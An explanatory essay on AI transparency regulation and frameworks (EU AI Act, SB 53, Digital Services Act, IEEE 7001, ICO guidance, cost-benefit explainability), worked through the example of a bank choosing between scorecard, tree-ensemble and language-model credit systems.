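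To find out whether its model discriminates, the bank may need sensitive information, such as applicants' ethnic origin, that privacy law normally discourages it from using. The Omnibus lets companies process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including artificial data, would not serve the purpose. They must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but the new permission creates no such duty for a bank that only uses the system. The Omnibus also does not require anyone to publish error rates by group.

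American credit regulation has moved in the opposite direction. On 21 July 2026, Regulation B stopped recognising claims based on the effects of a neutral rule. A regulator applying it therefore has less reason to ask whether a model that does not use birthplace still refuses far more people born abroad.

### Developers of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as large language models. These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older ones comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The EU has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026.

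The rules entitle each audience to different information. Companies that build products on a model, such as a bank's supplier, must be told what the model can and cannot do. The EU's AI Office can ask for technical documentation, including how the developer trained the model and how much computing power that took. The public gets a summary of the training content, about which companies have voluntarily disclosed little. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. If the documents are not enough, the European Commission can conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if needed.

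California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers a smaller group. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish their procedures for managing catastrophic risks, release a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. They can leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must describe and justify the omissions and keep the full text for five years. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company in this group. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

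Because it is hard to trace how a language model reached an answer, both laws instead require accounts of tests, risks and safeguards. That makes them suitable for language models but of little help to a loan applicant, who could read every document that SB 53 requires and learn nothing about why a language model recommended refusing her loan.

### Ranking systems and the case of X

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that rank posts, videos or products to describe in their terms of use the main parameters that determine what people see, and why some parameters matter more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, assess the risks their systems create and pay for an independent audit every year.

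The duty to list the main parameters fits a system that adds up hand-chosen weights better than one that learns its own ranking. When X replaced most of its written rules with a model based on Grok, it could still list the inputs and the reactions the model predicted, but a list of inputs does not show how much each one matters. A platform can meet the duty with a description that is accurate but too general to be useful, and to that extent the law requires less disclosure for learned systems.

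Regulators and researchers have stronger rights. The Commission can require a very large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its algorithms and to provide data. Approved researchers can apply for internal data to study risks to society, under procedures that took effect in October 2025. A platform that objects on grounds of trade secrecy or security has to propose another way to provide the data. Researchers can also use publicly accessible data, such as posts and view counts, without the full approval process. With this information they can study a feed's effects even if nobody understands its model.

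The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, in its first decision that a platform had broken the Act. X had sold a "verified" mark without properly verifying who held the accounts, kept an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstructed researchers' access to public data. None of these failures resulted from a complex model, and X could have corrected them all without explaining any of its rankings. In January 2026 the Commission extended a separate investigation to cover the risks of X's switch to ranking based on Grok. That investigation should be a better test of how the law handles a system that is hard to explain.

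### Public records of government algorithms

Britain asks government bodies to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record has a short summary for general readers, followed by a longer section for specialists on the data, the model, the risks and the role of staff. This format works well even for systems that are hard to explain, since a department can state a language model's purpose and who checks its output without being able to explain its answers.

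Compliance has been poor. The rule became mandatory for central government departments in February 2024, through government policy rather than an Act of Parliament. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee. In a National Audit Office survey from autumn 2023, about 32 of 87 public bodies (37%) already used AI. Some of these bodies had more than one AI tool, and the standard also covers simpler algorithms, so the records probably left out many tools, though nobody can calculate how many without a complete list of those in use. A member of the public who finds no record for a benefits office cannot tell whether the office has no such tool or has failed to report one.

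## How the factors combine in choosing transparency measures

A law may require the bank to explain its refusals, but the bank still has to decide how much to explain, to whom and in what form. It should decide before it builds or buys a system, because no one can later check logs that the software didn't keep. Engineers, regulators and academic researchers have each published a framework for making this choice.

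### Levels for each audience

The engineers' framework is IEEE 7001, a standard that the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in 2021. It applies to any system that makes its own decisions, from robot toys to loan software. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the standard works, based on the pre-publication draft.

The draft divides audiences into users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Every level is a requirement that an assessor can find to be met or not met. The published standard keeps the five groups and five levels, according to IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. For robots, the draft's scales for two of the groups are, in short:

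| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive simulation | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
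| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Before building a system, designers can use the scales to write a specification. They start from the intended use and its risks, then set a level for each group and give their reasons. Once the system is finished, an assessor examines it and reports the levels it reaches, with evidence.

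The standard does not set the level a system should reach. Winfield and colleagues leave that to a separate assessment of the harm the system could do. They also count a system as compliant if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a maker could correctly claim compliance for a robot whose only transparency measure is a manual. A buyer should therefore ask what level the system reaches for each of the five groups.

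### A cleaning robot for hospitals

One of their worked examples is a fictional maker of household vacuum cleaners that wants to sell a robot to hospitals and care homes. Its specification looks like this:

| Audience | Highest level | What the company has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 2 | A manual and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 2 | Lights and sounds that show what the robot is doing, visible signs of where its sensors are, and public information about the data it stores |
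| Safety certifiers | 3 | Safety certification, an account of how the company tested the design, and a simulation of the robot |
| Accident investigators | 3 | A log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 4 | Quality certification, an ethical risk assessment, ethical oversight within the company, and complete records of all three |

The scales for lawyers and users measure different things, so lawyers, who get level 4, will not necessarily understand the robot better than users, who get level 2. Level 4 for lawyers consists of records about the company, which already has the quality certificate, the oversight and the record-keeping. Level 4 for users would require a robot that answers hypothetical questions, but a nurse who wants to know whether the robot is about to turn left needs only a flashing light. The company stops at level 3 for investigators because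 the robot has few behaviours and does not learn, so an investigator can usually infer the reason for a decision from the log.

Writing down why a higher level of transparency is unnecessary is one of the most useful parts of the exercise. If the company later adds a model that learns the layout of each ward, anyone who reads the specification can see that the stated justification for not logging the reasons for the robot's actions no longer holds.

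The drafters deliberately set some levels beyond what designers could do in 2021. Levels 3 and 4 for users require robots to answer "why" and "what if" questions, which they could not yet do reliably, though methods were emerging. The higher levels for certifiers require ways to verify systems that learn, which was still a research problem. Even the cleaning robot's specification was ambitious, because level 3 for investigators requires a standard log format and none existed for robots in general.

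The draft defines transparency as honest information that is relevant to the causes of a decision. Any product that includes a language model can now give a fluent answer to "why did you just do that?", but a plausible story does not meet that definition. For loan software, level 4 (what the system would have done in a different case) is easier than level 3 (why it did what it did). The bank can run its model to find out what it would have done if the applicant owed 12,000, whereas to explain why, the bank has to choose between explanation methods that may disagree.

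### Matching explanations to what people want to know

IEEE 7001 has no separate group for people who are the subject of a decision. An applicant refused by a bank, for example, is not a user of the bank's software but needs more transparency than a member of the public does. *Explaining decisions made with AI*, a framework from Britain's data protection regulator (the ICO) and its national institute for data science and AI (The Alan Turing Institute), starts with the person affected by the decision.

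An organisation begins with five facts about the decision: the sector, the effect on the person, the kind of data, the urgency and the audience. From these it works out which of six types of explanation to put first. In lending, they would be:

- rationale: why the bank refused the loan
- responsibility: who built and runs the system, and whom to contact
- data: what information the bank used and where it came from
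- fairness: what the bank did to prevent discrimination
- safety and performance: how accurate and reliable the system is
- impact: what the refusal means for the applicant.

Rationale and responsibility usually come first, according to the ICO's *Task 1*. The rest depend on the circumstances, as the ICO's *What are the contextual factors?* shows. A loan decision uses data about behaviour, which people can change and may dispute, so the applicant should also hear about the data and fairness. The bank should give reasons that fit normal lending practice, in plain language. A patient who receives an urgent diagnosis based on genetic data cannot change the data and has little time, so may care more about what the result means and how reliable it is.

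These priorities come partly from research into what the public wants, which is a strength, but as a result the framework sometimes recommends reassurance. The ICO suggests that people without relevant expertise may benefit more from knowing whom to contact, or that the system is safe, than from knowing the reasons for a decision. This is reasonable if somebody else checks the reasons. In the ICO's example, a patient leaves them to a doctor. But a loan applicant rarely has her own expert, and no expert could fully check a language model's reasons.

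The guidance dates from May 2020 (Hackston, 2021, *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’*). The ICO put it under review after a new data law passed in June 2025, but still listed it among its existing guidance in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). A statutory code on AI and automated decisions should eventually carry more weight, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described it as forthcoming on 13 November 2026. In the meantime, the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions advises organisations to avoid overly technical explanations of algorithms (Inside Privacy, *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*).

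### Weighing an explanation against its cost

Neither framework says when a further explanation stops being worth the trouble. Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020), in *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, propose a method for that. An organisation first describes the context: the audience, the possible harm, the law, and whether the system needs explanations to work safely or win its users' trust. It then looks at which technical tools could supply explanations. Finally, it chooses the global and local explanations for which

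total social benefit − total social cost

is greatest. The method's output is a package, such as a short public description of the system, a letter for each refused applicant and a log that the bank keeps for two years.

Beaudouin and colleagues list seven costs: designing the explanation, losing accuracy, keeping logs, revealing trade secrets, conflicting with aims such as security, limiting one's freedom to decide differently later, and slowing innovation. The limit on later decisions is easy to overlook. If the bank tells one applicant that it refused her because her debts exceeded 40% of her income, refusing the next applicant for debts of 38% will be awkward. This is a cost to the bank, but applicants benefit from a lender that sticks to its rules.

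Suppose a letter giving the main reasons for a refusal costs the bank $1 and is worth $10 to the average refused applicant. Also telling the applicant what change would have led to approval costs another $2 and is worth another $8. An expert's report on the file costs $300 and is worth $50. The bank should send every refused applicant the letter with the suggested change, but not the report. Now suppose that one in five people who contest a refusal was refused because of an error, and that correcting it is worth $4,000 to them. The report is then worth an average of $800 to those who contest, so the bank should provide it to them.

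It is much harder to put a monetary value on real benefits, so Beaudouin and colleagues accept scores of low, medium and high. A bank could easily choose scores that give the answer it prefers, and it has a motive to do so because it bears the costs while applicants receive most of the benefits. Beaudouin and colleagues argue that regulation is needed to correct this problem, and describe a procedure in which an independent body tests the operator's risk assessment before the system goes into use. A regulator should be particularly sceptical if a lender scores lost accuracy as a high cost, because readable models usually do almost as well as opaque ones on loan records.

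### One lender, three models

The three frameworks help the bank decide what each audience should get, but what it can provide depends on the model it chooses. The table compares a scorecard, an ensemble of several hundred decision trees, and a language model that reads the whole file. Each cell gives the best measure available and the factor that limits it most.

| Audience | Scorecard | Ensemble of trees | Language model |
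|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her points, her data and a change that would be enough. Limit: comprehension | Her data and answers to what-if questions. Limit: secrecy | Her data and repeated reruns with changed facts. Limit: technical opacity |
| Loan officer | The card, with warnings about unusual files. Limit: comprehension | Accuracy on similar applicants, with the same warnings. Limit: comprehension | Reasons that point to entries in the file. Limit: technical opacity |
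| Regulator | The card and the lending records. Limit: missing outcomes | The model, with records to run through it. Limit: secrecy | Large tests with changed facts, and logs. Limit: technical opacity |
| Public | The card and refusal rates by group. Limit: secrecy | Refusal and error rates by group. Limit: secrecy |

The applicant's main obstacle depends on the model. The bank can show her everything that matters about a scorecard, so the main obstacle there is that she may not understand it or have time to check her data.

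She couldn't work through several hundred trees herself, so for the ensemble she needs the bank to rerun the model for her. Suppose she could change her debts, her savings, the size of the loan and its length, and each could take four realistic values. That makes 4⁴, or 256, possible applications. If the bank limits her to ten questions to stop rivals from copying the model, she can test about 4% of them. The bank's computer could try all 256 in moments and report the easiest change that works, but then she has to trust the bank's choice of what to report.

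With the language model, she might not learn why the bank refused her even if it allowed unlimited questions, because she could reword her letter in countless ways.

With the scorecard, the regulator lacks only the outcomes of refused applicants. With an ensemble, as with Rotterdam's welfare model, what the regulator can find depends on how much the bank and its supplier disclose. With a language model, the regulator would miss any influences that nobody thought to test for, even with full access.

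The public's row hardly changes, because the bank can count refusals whichever model it uses. A duty to disclose would therefore help the public in all three cases. For applicants and regulators, it would help most if the bank used an ensemble.

### Does the tightest limit decide the outcome?

For a single transparency measure, the most restrictive obstacle determines how much transparency is achievable, so work on any other obstacle is wasted. Automatic passport gates at European airports are an example. Beaudouin and colleagues note that these gates should not generally keep personal data, including the reason why a traveller's face did not match the passport. A rejected traveller therefore cannot find out why, even if the matching software is simple, public and easy to understand, because there is no record to apply it to.

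The missing records also make it hard to test whether the gates reject people with some skin colours more often. But the operator could pay volunteers with different skin colours to walk through the gates and count the rejections. This test doesn't need any travellers' data, so the missing records don't prevent it.

When several measures could answer the same question, the best result is

T = max over measures ( min over obstacles L )

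where L is the level of transparency that an obstacle allows for a given measure. Each measure is as good as its worst obstacle allows, and the audience can use the best measure. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a language model treats people differently because of their birthplace. With invented grades from 0 to 5, the choice might look like this:

| Measure | Level allowed by technical understanding | Level allowed by disclosure | Level allowed by the regulator's skill and time | Result |
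|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the parameters | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Changing the birthplace and comparing decisions | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

The regulator can reach level 3 even though the model is almost unreadable. A research breakthrough that raised the model's readability from 1 to 2 would not raise that level, but persuading the bank to allow more tests would. Effort spent on easing the tightest limit can therefore also be wasted if another measure avoids that limit.

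However, a substitute for an explanation has to answer the same question. Suppose a bank refuses 30% of applicants born abroad and 30% of those born in the country. The software misreads some foreign bank statements and wrongly refuses 40 applicants born abroad, but a second fault wrongly approves 40 others born abroad. These errors cancel out, so the refusal rates look fair despite the 40 wrongful refusals. Outcome statistics can replace an explanation when the regulator asks about average treatment, but an applicant who was wrongly refused can't learn from them what went wrong.

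Courts have insisted on this difference. In 2017 an American court found that teachers in Houston had to be able to replicate the scores their schools used to rank them, so that they could check for mistakes. Statistics about all teachers would not have let them do this. In 2020 a court in The Hague objected to a Dutch system for predicting social security fraud because, without explanations, people could not challenge the reports about them and the court could not verify that the system did not discriminate. Good outcome statistics might have largely met the second objection, but not the first.

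The obstacles also affect one another, which the formula doesn't account for. Replacing a language model with a scorecard makes the system easier to understand, and it also makes audits cheaper, letters shorter and cryptographic proofs practical. Disclosing a model that ordinary people can't read may still improve their understanding if a consumer group studies it and publishes a guide.

### When the required level is out of reach

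Suppose the bank decides that every refused applicant needs an accurate account of the main causes of the refusal. It can provide this with a scorecard but not with a language model. If it still wants to use the language model, it has four options.

**A simpler model** is the best response when the data form a table, because it helps almost every audience and loses little accuracy. It is harder to defend when accuracy matters a great deal and a complex model is clearly better. Beaudouin and colleagues give the example of money laundering. They cite estimates that criminal transfers amount to 1–2% of the world's economic output and that the authorities seize less than 1% of that money. If world output is about $100 trillion, seizing one further percentage point would recover $10–20 billion a year. According to a banking association's report, banks have named explainability as one reason for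 not adopting better detection systems, though this doesn't show that simpler models would miss much more. The example is still a reason for caution about requiring readable models everywhere, especially where a model only selects transfers for an investigator to examine.

The bank could use the language model more narrowly, letting it approve loans but never refuse them. If the model approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, the scorecard decides the other 400 and supplies a reason for each refusal. The bank would still have to publish who benefits from the quick approvals, since the language model could favour people who write like past borrowers.

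Engineers use a related device called a safety cage. When an input lies outside the range where the model is reliable, the safety cage raises an alert and passes the case to a procedure that does not use the model. This catches strange inputs but not ordinary-looking mistakes, such as a debt figure of 13,000 that should have been 11,000.

Limits on use are also hard to enforce when the output goes to a person. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on the case of a defendant named Loomis, whose judge had seen his COMPAS score before sentencing him. The court did not order the release of the source code. It upheld the sentence because the score had played an insignificant part, but said that such a score may not determine a sentence and must come with written warnings about its limits, including evidence of racial disparities. This compromise let courts keep a tool that might be useful,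 but nobody can easily verify how much a score influenced a judge who has seen it, so the restriction depends on the judge's own account.

A loan officer who makes the decision can listen to the applicant, consider a new job contract and give a reason that the applicant can dispute. At half an hour each, 400 files would take 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's full-time work, which many lenders could afford. But people are not transparent either. An officer who dislikes an applicant's accent may reject her and sincerely believe that her debts were the reason, and nobody can repeat the decision with only the accent changed to find out.

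The arrangement fails if the officer merely approves what the model recommends. Beaudouin and colleagues point out that people may become too trusting as a system grows more reliable, so this risk could increase as the model improves. A human decision closes the gap only if the officer forms a view before seeing the recommendation and has the time and authority to disagree with it. Meeting these conditions may leave the bank with little reason to use the language model.

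**No deployment.** French law comes close to forbidding the use of unexplainable algorithms for some government decisions. When an algorithm is the sole basis for a decision that significantly affects someone, the authorities must be able to explain to that person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it worked in their case. The French Constitutional Court concluded in 2018 that this requirement rules out algorithms that change their own rules without the responsible authority's control. Beaudouin and colleagues think it also appears to rule out neural networks unless robust explanation tools become available.

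The case for such a ban is strongest when a mistake would be serious, the people affected cannot go elsewhere and no other measure would answer their question. This is more often true of someone wrongly denied a state benefit than of someone refused a loan, who can try another bank. The case against the ban is that the old procedure may be worse. If officials working without the algorithm make twice as many mistakes and give vague reasons for them, the ban protects the right to an explanation but harms the people it was meant to help.

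A lender can test whether the language model predicts defaults better than the scorecard by running both for a year, without acting on the language model's recommendations, and comparing their predictions on the loans it made. It will learn little about the applicants the scorecard refused unless it also lends to a random sample of them. But if the language model predicts defaults no better than the scorecard, the lender has no reason to accept the extra opacity.
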